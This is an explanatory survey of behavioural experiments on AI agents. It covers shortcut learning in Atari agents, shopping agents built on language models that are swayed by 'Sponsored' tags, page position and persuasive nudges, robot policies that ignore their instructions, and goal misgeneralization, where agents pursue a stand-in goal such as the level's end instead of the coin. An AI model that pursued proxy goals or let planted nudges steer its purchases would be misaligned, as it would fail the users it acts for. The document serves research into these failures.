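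By 2025, HackAtari had more than 224 variations of over 33 games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, used 32 of them, across 17 games, to look for shortcuts in agents trained only on the original versions. Earlier researchers had mostly made games harder, but a lower score in a harder game is weak evidence of shortcuts, because even a player who understood the original might do worse. Blüml and colleagues therefore chose mainly variations that should be easier or no harder, such as one with stationary cars on the road.

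To check this choice, they recruited people online and gave each person one of 15 games. Participants practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded their scores, and then played one variation for 15 minutes. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in two places and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study and the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing or had technical problems, which left 128, so the results are based on 128 people.

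People did better on 13 of the 15 variations than on the original games. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where police cars replaced two of the banks, and more clearly in Ms Pac-Man, where the maze changed. The agents usually did worse on the variations.

| Game and change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent frozen | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
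| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms Pac-Man, different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues subtract the score of a player that acts at random:

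change = [(A′ − R′) − (A − R)] / |A − R|

Here A and A′ are the agent's scores in the original game and the variation, and R and R′ are the random player's. In Pong, the random player scores −20.6 in both versions, so the PPO agents fall from 38.6 points above random play to 5.6, a loss of 85 per cent. IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of a game at once, loses 10 per cent.

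The IMPALA agents lost more than half their score on ten of the 15 games. Applying the formula to the scores in the paper's appendix gives 14 such games for DQN, 13 for PPO and 12 or 13 for two variants of DQN. A third variant, C51, lost more than half its score on eight of the ten games for which the researchers had trained agents.

IMPALA's total includes Bowling, which is a questionable case. IMPALA's raw score there rose from 45 to 62, but the formula counts the change as a loss because the random player's score rose further, from 63 to 90. Without Bowling, the total is nine out of 14. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's data collection and smoother updates may explain its relative robustness, but they did not test this.

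Agents that received objects instead of raw pixels generally coped better, particularly with changes of colour. Those with readable decision trees lost less than 30 per cent on nine of the 15 games. They still lost heavily on most games in which the rules or movement changed.

### What a lower score can mean

Blüml and colleagues conclude that their agents consistently rely on shortcuts. The main objection is that a lower score in an altered game may only show that an agent adapts poorly to anything unfamiliar. They accept this objection for harder versions of a game and use simplified ones to avoid it. But simplifying a game only rules out added difficulty as the explanation for a lower score. An easier game can still be unfamiliar, and people may do well in it because they adapt quickly.

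The toy Pong game shows why this matters. Suppose an agent uses only the ball, but its network also contains a stray, untrained weight on 1 − bp. The logit for "up" is then

2.2b − 2.2(1 − bp)

The agent plays sensibly in training. If the experimenter freezes the opponent low while the ball is high, b is 1 and p is −1, so the logit is 2.2 − 4.4 = −2.2. The agent then moves up with probability 0.1, just like the agent that follows the opponent's paddle. But it has not learned that shortcut. It fails because of a weight that never affected its training.

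Some results look more like a response to unfamiliar frames than like a shortcut. In the game Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. The study included two versions with all the cars stopped, each with the cars in different places. The scores below count successful crossings.

| Algorithm | Original | All cars stopped | All cars stopped, "edge" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
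| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |
| MDQN | 34 | 0 | 40 |
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |

PPO failed in one version and beat its usual score in the other, while IMPALA did the opposite. If PPO had simply learned to rely on moving cars, it should have failed in both. The exact arrangement of the cars seems to matter more than their lack of movement.

Colour changes raise a similar difficulty. The PPO agents received small greyscale images, while people saw the game in colour. A person can easily adjust to a red ball, but for the agent the new colour changes the ball's brightness, which could make it harder to distinguish from its surroundings. Results for colour may also not transfer between agents. Turning every brick in Breakout red did not lower the score of this study's DQN agents, but recoloured bricks nearly eliminated the reward of the DQN agents in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep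 Reinforcement Learning*.

In other variations, the agent may lack a skill that it never needed. Kangaroo agents tend to collect points by punching monkeys instead of climbing to the captive joey. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safe but also removes the agents' source of points. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on this easier version from the start, and those agents also scored 0. The same happened in Donkey Kong without its barrels. A score of 0 in these games therefore does not necessarily mean that an agent relied on a misleading cue.

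The comparison with people also has limits. Everyone played the variation last, after at least 25 minutes on the original, so part of the improvement may come from practice. A control group that played only the original would have shown how much. The participants were also beginners, who averaged 8 points in Breakout, compared with 391 for the PPO agents, and lost heavily in both versions of Pong. Beginners have more room to improve and fewer habits to unlearn than an agent trained on 200 million frames, or about 900 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Expert players would have been a closer match, but Blüml and colleagues avoided them because experts might do well at any video game.

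A sample instruction page for participants also describes the modification, in this case that all the cars are stopped. No agent received such a hint. The researchers later asked participants to name the change, so it is unclear how many knew about it in advance.

The case for a shortcut is much stronger in Pong because it rests on more than the lower score. The decision tree had already pointed to the opponent's paddle, and the near-perfect correlation explains why training would reward using it. The frozen version is also learnable, since PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained on it reached 18.1 points. Unfamiliarity alone evidently doesn't make it unplayable, because some agents could play it without any training on it. IMPALA's score barely fell, and PPO agents that received images showing only the game's objects went from 18 or 19 points to 12, while PPO agents that received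 ordinary frames fell to −15.

It is still unclear whether the individual deep agents use the shortcut, because the tree that exposed it belonged to a different type of agent. Recording their movements would help more than another average score. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle should make predictable errors, moving up when that paddle is above its own and down when it is below. When the ball is low and the opponent's paddle is high, the toy agent with the untrained weight almost always moves down, correctly, because its logit is −2.2 − 4.4 = −6.6. In the same position, the paddle-using agent moves up with probability 0.9. A test that places the opponent both above and below the ball can therefore distinguish two agents that fail equally badly when the ball is high.

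## Randomised experiments on language-model and robot agents

The tests on Atari agents relied on a simulator that the experimenter could edit, and often on outputs the experimenter could read directly. An experimenter testing a commercial shopping assistant built on a language model usually has neither and sees only which product the agent puts in the basket, but can still control the page the agent reads.

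In a real online shop, well-liked products tend to have more reviews and better positions on the page, so a record of purchases, like a recording of ordinary play, cannot separate the effects of these attributes. The experimenter therefore builds many versions of the page and sets each attribute at random, independently of the others. If the agent then chooses products more often when they are cheaper, the lower price is causing the increase.

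### The conditional logit model

To estimate the effect of each attribute from such choices, economists often use the conditional logit model. It gives each product j on the page a utility,

Vⱼ = β₁x₁ⱼ + β₂x₂ⱼ + … + θⱼ

and turns the utilities into choice probabilities:

P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σ exp(Vₖ), summing over all products k on the page

The x's are the displayed attributes, such as the product's rating or whether it has a certain tag (1 if it does, 0 if it doesn't). Each coefficient β is one attribute's weight. The term θⱼ covers whatever the experimenter left unchanged about the product, such as its brand. The formula follows if each utility also includes a random error from the type I extreme value distribution and the agent picks the product with the highest total.

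This is the softmax function again, but here the experimenter fits it from outside the agent, by finding the coefficients that make the recorded choices most probable. A good fit doesn't mean that the agent calculates utilities.

If a change adds Δ to one product's utility and leaves the others unchanged, it multiplies that product's odds, P/(1 − P), by e^Δ. Suppose a tag has a coefficient of 1.06 and the agent would choose the product 10 per cent of the time without it. Without the tag, the odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. The tag multiplies them by e^1.06, or 2.89, to give 0.321. The new probability is 0.321/1.321, or about 24 per cent.

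The same tag would raise a probability of 1 per cent to only 2.8 per cent, but a probability of 50 per cent to 74 per cent. A coefficient's effect in percentage points therefore depends on the starting probability.

The model also assumes that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two products doesn't depend on what else is on the page. A model with constant weights would misdescribe an agent that discards everything below four stars and then buys the cheapest remaining product. The experimenter could still fit the model to the agent's choices, but the coefficients would be averages over the pages in the experiment.

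### What shopping agents choose

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, ran this kind of experiment in a mock shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They used eight product categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 random scenarios for each. The agent received a screenshot and a request to choose something suitable for a typical person.

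Each scenario shuffled the products' positions and reassigned three tags: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and a warning that only a few items remained. It also multiplied prices and review counts by random factors and moved each rating up or down. No product could have two tags, so the tags weren't fully independent, but the statistical model estimates their effects jointly.

The table shows the change in choice probability for a product that each model would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time. The researchers give the figures for the tags and the rating, and the other two rows are calculated from their coefficients.

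| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Twice as many reviews | 12.9% | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Price 10 per cent higher | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

Each effect here went in the same direction for every model, but its size varied. The low-stock warning had a detectable effect only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which chose products with the warning less often.

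A product's position strongly affected how often the agents chose it. With eight identical products, an agent unaffected by position would choose each one 12.5 per cent of the time. The coefficients imply that GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left product about 37 per cent of the time and the bottom-right one about 4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 would most often choose the second product in the top row, about 27 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third, about 20 per cent of the time.

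These coefficients apply only within the range the experiment covered. GPT-4.1's coefficient for ratings is 8.3 per star, so a full extra star would multiply a product's odds by about 4,000. But the rating of a product that started at 4.5 stars varied only between 4.1 and 4.9, so the experiment provides no evidence about a change that large.

A new model version can reverse an effect. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview slightly favoured the bottom row (a coefficient of −0.07 for the top row), while the release favoured the top row (0.59). With the same products on offer, one washing machine's share of choices fell by 25.6 percentage points.

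The researchers also repeated their main experiment about seven weeks later. They found no significant change in Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown. An estimate for a hosted model therefore needs a date as well as a version name.

### An effect depends on what else varies

In a separate test, Allouah and colleagues made one listing slightly cheaper than otherwise identical alternatives. GPT-4.1 failed to choose the cheaper listing only about 9 per cent of the time.

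Its price coefficient of −1.61, however, implies that even a 10 per cent discount would multiply the odds of choosing a listing by only 1.19, raising the probability from 12.5 to 14.5 per cent.

The coefficient came from pages where ratings, reviews, tags and brands all varied, so a small price difference seldom decided the choice. When the listings were otherwise identical, only price and position could affect the choice.

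Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, deliberately varied the competing attributes. Their software intercepts each page from a shopping site and edits it before the agent reads it. The agent sees two similar products in separate browser tabs and adds one to its cart. On some trials, one page contains an extra sentence, or nudge, such as "This product is a best seller!"

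The researchers tested each of 17 models on 1,500 combinations of 50 product pairs, ten nudges and three conditions (no nudge, or a nudge on either product). They repeated the experiment with new pairs that had equal ratings, and then with those pairs after making the prices equal too. They report effects as percentage-point changes in the probability of choosing a product.

In the original pairs, a higher rating raised that probability by about 34 to 81 percentage points for 14 of the 17 models. The effect of price was usually smaller, but it grew in most models when the ratings matched. The table shows six of the models.

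| Model | Being cheaper, original pairs | Being cheaper, ratings equal | Nudge, original pairs | Nudge, ratings and prices equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.2 | 93.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| o3 | 15.2 | 83.3 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5 | 24.5 | 75.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4 | 61.7 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 32.5 | 20.4 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6.4 | −6.4 | 23.9 | 41.5 |

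Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini were the only models whose price effect did not grow. The pairs with equal ratings also contained different products from the original pairs, so matching the ratings may not account for the whole change. The last step avoids this problem because it used the same pairs. When the researchers made the prices equal, the previously cheaper product lost its advantage in nearly every model, which suggests that the agents had responded to the price itself and not to something else that cheaper products have in common.

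An attribute's average effect can change greatly even when the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent choosing between two products always buys the higher-rated one, and buys the cheaper one when the ratings are equal. If ratings are unrelated to price and never tie, being cheaper has no average effect on a product's chance of being bought. If ratings tie in 30 per cent of pairs, being cheaper raises that chance by 30 percentage points, and if they always tie, by 100.

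Cherep and colleagues suggest that agents use hierarchical rules of this kind. The growth of the price effect is weak evidence for that, because a conditional logit agent with constant coefficients would also produce it. If a lower price is worth 1 unit of utility and a higher rating 2 units, the agent chooses the cheaper product with probability 0.95 when it also has the higher rating and 0.27 when it has the lower one. Averaged over these two cases, the agent chooses the cheaper product 22 percentage points more often than the more expensive one. With equal ratings the difference is 46 points, although the agent gives price the same weight.

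The researchers got better evidence from a further test, in which they varied the size of the differences. Doubling the price had only a modest effect on the choice, and for most of the models tested, a one-point difference in rating rarely produced a significant preference. If the agents gave price or rating a constant weight, large differences would affect the choice much more than small ones. The agents seem to respond mainly to which product is better on an attribute, and much less to how much better it is.

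### Sampling noise

The standard errors in the eight-product study are small enough to establish the larger effects but not the smaller ones. For Claude Sonnet 4 and a product that starts at 10 per cent, the 95 per cent interval is about 22 to 27 per cent with the "Overall Pick" tag. With the "Sponsored" tag, it is about 7.8 to almost exactly 10 per cent, so the effect of that tag might be close to zero.

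Extra trials on the same products add little precision, much like extra frames from the same few agents. Cherep and colleagues ran each model 1,500 times on only 50 pairs of products with equal ratings. Choices between the same two products tend to agree, so the researchers calculated standard errors that allow for this. With those standard errors, Claude Sonnet 4's price effect of 20.4 points was not statistically significant.

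The small human sample adds further noise. Thirty people each made 50 of the choices given to the agents, and the estimated effects were 5 points for a higher rating, 9.4 for a lower price and 9.9 for a nudge. Only the nudge's effect was significant. The researchers describe the agents as often three to ten times as susceptible as people, but that ratio is very uncertain when the human effect could be zero. The absolute gap is more reliable, since many of the agents' effects exceeded 40 points.

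### Wording and settings

Both studies found that small changes in text can alter choices a great deal. Allouah and colleagues gave a language model the sales figures for eight products and asked it to rewrite the title of one of them. After the rewrite, the product's share of choices rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on which model made the choices. One mouse pad's share of GPT-4.1's choices rose by 21.8 points when its new title put the size, material and non-slip surface near the front.

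About a quarter of the 24 combinations of product category and model showed a statistically significant change. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result. The largest gains are probably overestimates, because the combinations that stand out tend to be those in which chance increased the measured gain.

In the study with pairs of products, the most effective nudge was a claim that the product was the top pick of Wirecutter, a review site. An average over ten nudges therefore depends on which sentences the experimenter wrote. Cherep and colleagues call the agents "strongly biased choosers", but some of the nudges contain relevant information. A two-for-one offer is a good reason to buy, and a reviewer's recommendation may be one too. The experiment shows that the agents respond to the nudges, but does not establish that they should ignore them.

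An agent's instructions also affect its choices. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to disregard position, the position effects of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did not change significantly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row weakened but did not disappear. Telling the agents to prioritise price had a much larger effect. GPT-4.1's price coefficient went from −1.6 to −9.2, and the advantage of an "Overall Pick" tag nearly disappeared.

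User profiles had similar effects on the agents in the other study. An expert recommendation had almost no effect when the profile described the user as not trusting experts, but the agents followed it nearly every time when the profile described the user as valuing experts highly. The estimates made without a profile are best understood as defaults for when the user has expressed no preference.

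More recent evidence suggests that position effects also depend on how much an agent reasons. Wadi and Ma (2026), in *Does Rank Still Matter?*, ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five language models at different levels of reasoning effort. Position affected the final choice mainly at lower effort. The agents were also less likely to open listings in the middle of the page, and more effort reduced this tendency in every model that had it. The strong position effects found in 2025 may therefore not apply to an agent that reasons for longer.

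### Limits of simulated pages

The mock shop shows everything on one page, so an agent never has to search, open a product's details or compare sellers. In the other experiment, the agent must choose between exactly two products. These simplifications make the effects easier to measure, but they remove stages that could change the outcome of a real purchase. In Wadi and Ma's sessions, for example, a listing's position affected whether an agent looked at it.

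When Allouah and colleagues replaced the screenshot with a plain text list, position effects remained, so these effects cannot be due only to how the models process images. However, the favoured positions changed. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the first item in the list but had preferred the middle columns on the web page.

Random attributes can also look wrong to an agent that knows the products. In the tests with one slightly better listing, some models rejected it and said the difference might be a display error or an outdated price. These explanations may not be the real reason for the choice, but it is possible that the models were reacting to an implausible page. An agent might also recognise the situation as a test, a problem discussed later in connection with agents' objectives.

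### Robots that see a scene and read an instruction

Robot policies allow a similar experiment with two kinds of input. A vision-language-action model (VLA) receives camera images and a written instruction and produces the movements of a robot arm. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as picking up a can of soup.

In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) altered these tasks in seven ways and measured how often ten policies still succeeded. On average, the success rate fell by 62 percentage points when they moved the camera and by 60 when they changed the arm's starting pose. Rewording the instruction lowered it by 25 points, and only new background textures lowered it less.

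The effect of rewording an instruction is hard to interpret because the meaning stays the same. A policy that responds to that meaning should succeed as before, and so should a policy that does not use the instruction.

The researchers therefore removed the instruction entirely. One of the strongest policies, OpenVLA-OFT, did about as well as before on tasks that involve picking up an object, and clearly worse only on long tasks with several steps. The researchers then asked for a different object in the same scene, for instance tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robots tended to carry out the original task.

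The camera images mattered, since success also fell almost to zero when the researchers blacked them all out. But for several policies, moving the target object reduced success much more than adding distracting objects did, which suggests that these policies had partly learned where the target usually is.

Training can encourage a policy to ignore its instructions. *APT* (2026) expresses the reason as an inequality:

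I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

Here a is the action, ℓ the instruction and v the image. The left side measures how much the instruction helps to predict the action once the image is known. The right side is the remaining uncertainty about the instruction given the image. If every training scene has a single task, the right side is 0 and the instruction adds nothing. If 99 per cent of the demonstrations in a scene share one instruction and the rest share another, the right side is 0.06, compared with 0.69 for an even split. A policy that uses only the image can then do almost as well in training as one that also uses the instruction.

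*LangForce* (2026) found a gap of about this kind in practice. A policy that received only images succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials on 24 tabletop tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for one that also received instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also reports that every policy it tested kept a high success rate on LIBERO after the researchers removed the instructions.

Instructions can still affect what a robot does. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two newer VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two models also trained to predict future video frames. They kept the scene fixed and changed the instruction to name a different object that the robot could see and reach. The table shows which object the robot went for.

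| Policy and setting | Object named in the new instruction | Original object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 86.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 96.5% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 98.3% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 96.3% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 80.8% |
| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 94.2% |

Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence, however, lowered π0.5's success on the original simulated tasks from 98.2 to 64.9 per cent. A policy that ignored the text would have succeeded as often as before, so the instruction affected the robot's behaviour, even though it did not control which object the robot picked up. Part of the drop may have occurred because the random sentence was unfamiliar, since replacing only the nouns with random ones lowered success by less than 2 points.

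The instruction mattered much more in LIBERO's "Goal" tasks, which all take place in the same scene, so the image alone doesn't show which task to do. Random sentences lowered the success of all four policies on these tasks from at least 97 per cent to 12 per cent or less. This fits the inequality above, because a policy has to use the instruction when training on such tasks.

Newer policies succeed more often under the LIBERO-Plus changes. One policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) succeeded in 69.7 per cent of trials after camera changes, 66.0 per cent after changes to the arm's starting pose and 80.1 per cent after rewording. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9 per cent after rewording for another policy, but cautions that such results do not show that the policy understands all variations of language. A policy can ignore its instructions and still score highly when they are reworded,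 so only a test with a different target can show improvement in following them.

A robot may change its movement when the instruction changes without locating the object that the instruction names. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes policies that follow the scene from policies that use the instruction only to select a familiar trajectory. When told to fetch soup, a policy of the second kind might reach towards the soup's usual place even if the soup has been moved.

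An experimenter could separate these possibilities by randomising the instruction and the objects' positions independently, then fitting a choice model to where the robot reaches. The model would have separate coefficients for the named object's present position, its usual position and the object that normally goes with the scene. In existing simulation results, π0.5 went for the original object 6.7 times as often as for the named one, so being the scene's usual target added about 1.9 more units of utility than being named in the instruction. For GR00T N1.7, the difference was about 4.3 units.

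## Inferring a goal from choices between objects

Researchers asked a robot for tomato sauce, and it reached for the soup. Their new instruction had separated two goals that coincided in training. Experiments on the goals of game-playing agents work the same way. The experimenter picks two possible goals that coincide throughout training, so that pursuing either earns the same reward, then puts them in different places and records where the agent goes.

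Suppose a mouse learns to solve mazes in which the cheese always lies in one corner. A mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner take the same path until someone moves the cheese. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level (here, a maze) as distinguishing if some policy that is best at the stand-in goal (reaching the corner) is not best at the intended goal (reaching the cheese), and as non-distinguishing otherwise.

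Missing the cheese does not prove that the mouse wants the corner, since a mouse that blunders into walls also misses the cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares two descriptions of an agent's path, one in which the agent mostly moves towards some particular square and one in which it follows a fixed rule that responds only to what lies directly ahead. The researchers tested this on computer-generated paths in a simple grid. Paths to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route. The calculation needs a list of all possible goals and soon becomes unmanageable in larger games.

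### The moved coin

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns it a reward of 10. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places the agent could reach. The agents still handled the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

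An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin. Their trained agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline implied, even when training had always put it at the end. A later study, *CoinRun* (2023), reports a similar comparison. Its standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The study suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

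"Run to the end of the level" could still mean either heading right or heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested which it was by letting the agent pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall in 114 cases, and every time it went through and kept going right. Other descriptions of the goal may still fit, and there are formal limits on how far behaviour can narrow them down.

The value estimate suggested a different goal. It was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training, and fell once the agent had passed through. Anyone inferring the goal from it would have expected the agent to stop at the wall or go back to it. In a separate comparison of 950 images with and without a coin, the coin made no detectable difference to the estimate. Saliency maps had been less clear. They highlighted the wall at least as much as the coin, so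 the coin might still have mattered somewhat.

### Corners, colours and keys

Langosco and colleagues repeated the test in mazes. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere.

In a second maze experiment, the rewarded object, a yellow diagonal line, appeared in random places, so position could not serve as the stand-in goal. In the test, the agent had to choose between a yellow gem, which had the familiar colour, and a red diagonal line, which had the familiar shape. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Neither choice is clearly a mistake, because training never specified whether the reward was for yellow things or for lines.

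In the third game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes held twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It occasionally spent the rest of the episode trying to collect the keys shown in its own inventory at the top of the screen. This suggests that the agent responded to the picture of a key, wherever it appeared, more than to what a key is for. The language model that picked up a useless key in a maze without doors behaved similarly, though much less often.

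### How often the goals must separate in training

Randomizing the coin's position in just 2 per cent of CoinRun training levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin, and randomizing it in more levels reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that placing the coin randomly within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

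Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the upper right corner of the maze and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In simplified versions of the corner maze and the keys game, Abdel Sadek and colleagues found that ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended one.

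A small share of levels that distinguish the two goals may have little effect on training, because an agent that pursues the stand-in goal still scores almost as well overall. Suppose the best possible score in every level is 1 and these levels make up a share α of the total. An agent that pursues the stand-in goal perfectly loses at most α on average. If α is 0.001, it scores at least 99.9 per cent of the maximum, so training that stops within 0.1 per cent of the best score may produce an agent with either goal.

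Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tried methods that choose training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. A level in which the agent walks past the cheese has high regret, so it comes up more often. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods trained agents to go to the cheese when 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing. Ordinary training still failed at that share. The regret-based methods did less well when distinguishing levels were rarer or regret was hard to estimate.

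### From choices to scores

One contest between a gem and a line shows which object the agent favours, but not how it would choose between either of them and something else. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran contests between many objects and asked whether a single scale could account for the results. Their model gives each object a score s and predicts

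P(A over B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the conditional logit model of the shopping experiments with two options and a single constant for each.

Suppose three objects A, B and C have scores of 1, 0 and −1. The model predicts that the agent chooses A over B with probability σ(1) = 0.73, B over C with the same probability, and A over C with probability σ(2) = 0.88. The first two probabilities therefore determine the third.

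Predicting contests left out of the fit is a useful test of coherence. An incoherent agent might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 73 per cent of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the model is fitted to all three contests, it gives the objects equal scores and predicts 50 per cent every time. If it is fitted to only the first two, it predicts that the agent will choose A over C 88 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 27 per cent.

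A test that checks only which object the agent chooses more often would miss a milder kind of incoherence. If the agent chose A over C 73 per cent of the time instead of 88, the order A, B, C would still hold, but the strength of its preference for A over C would not equal the sum of the strengths for A over B and B over C.

### What the agents preferred

Brown and Young's agents moved through generated mazes of 8 by 8 squares. Each agent earned a reward for reaching one kind of object, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for every other step. The rewarded objects came in three colours (black, red and blue) and four shapes (cross, diamond, plus and ring). The researchers trained one agent on each of the 12 combinations. They then trained copies of every agent on each of the eight red or black objects, which gave 96 agents trained in two stages. The main analysis covers these 108 agents. Another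 190 agents, whose training mazes also contained an unrewarded object, bring the total to 298.

For the tests, Brown and Young added the colour green and two new shapes, which made 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair, or 27,600 episodes. The researchers counted how often each agent reached each object first and how often it ran out of time after 200 steps.

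They compared these three outcomes in pairs, leaving out each outcome in turn. If an agent reaches A in 50 episodes, B in 10 and neither in 40, then A beats B with probability 50/60 = 0.83, A beats "neither" with probability 50/90 = 0.56, and B beats "neither" with probability 10/50 = 0.2. "Neither" has a score of zero, so a negative score for an object means that the agent is more likely to run out of time than to reach it.

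To test coherence, Brown and Young fitted each agent's scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict choices in the rest. Excluding near-ties, in which the two objects' shares differed by less than 10 percentage points, the higher-scoring object was the one chosen more often in 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, with a standard error of 0.18 points. The predicted probabilities were off by about 9 percentage points on average, partly because of sampling noise, as each observed share comes from at most 100 episodes. The result is substantive because nothing in training required the agents to rank unfamiliar objects consistently.

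Shape generally affected the agents' preferences more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects. But an agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red objects and was only weakly drawn to diamonds, so whether shape outweighs colour depends on the particular shape. The pattern also did not hold for the yellow gem and the red line, where the agent usually followed colour.

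Agents kept preferences they had learned from earlier goals. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage contained neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature and taught the agent much less about the new feature. For instance, when an agent trained on red diamonds was then trained on red crosses, the second stage mainly increased its preference for red.

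### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict preferences without observing the agent's choices. Their method, latent policy gradients, represents an agent by ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. It uses these numbers to calculate a value for each colour and shape, then adds an object's colour and shape values to get the object's value. The method simulates training by adjusting the ten numbers until the rewarded object's value reaches a target. Features that networks pick up easily gain value faster, and training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another.

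A simplified version shows how this produces the effects of training history. Suppose the target is 1.4, and all features start at 0, are equally easy to learn and do not affect one another. Each stage then splits the shortfall equally between the rewarded object's colour and shape.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
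| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

In the second row, a red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, because red has that value. Only 0.7 remains to be learned, so the cross gets half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage lowers it. Reversing the stages swaps the values of the two shapes. Brown and Young point out that this resembles a theory of animal conditioning, in which a signal that already predicts food prevents an animal from learning about a second signal.

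The full method uses the same 57 settings for all the agents. One can use the published settings to calculate its prediction for an agent trained only on red crosses. When offered a blue cross and a red ring, the agent should reach the cross in 58 per cent of episodes, the ring in 9 per cent and neither in 33 per cent.

The next table gives the average KL divergence between predicted and observed outcomes for all 298 agents. Lower is better, and 0 would be a perfect prediction.

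| Basis of the prediction | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 |
| Last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All stages, order ignored | 0.153 |
| All stages in order | 0.151 |
| Scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

An agent's earlier training clearly matters, but accounting for the order of the stages does little to improve the predictions overall. Order made a large difference mainly when the two goals shared a feature. The method also worked on kinds of training it had not been fitted to. With settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training, its predictions for agents with two stages had a divergence of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal probabilities.

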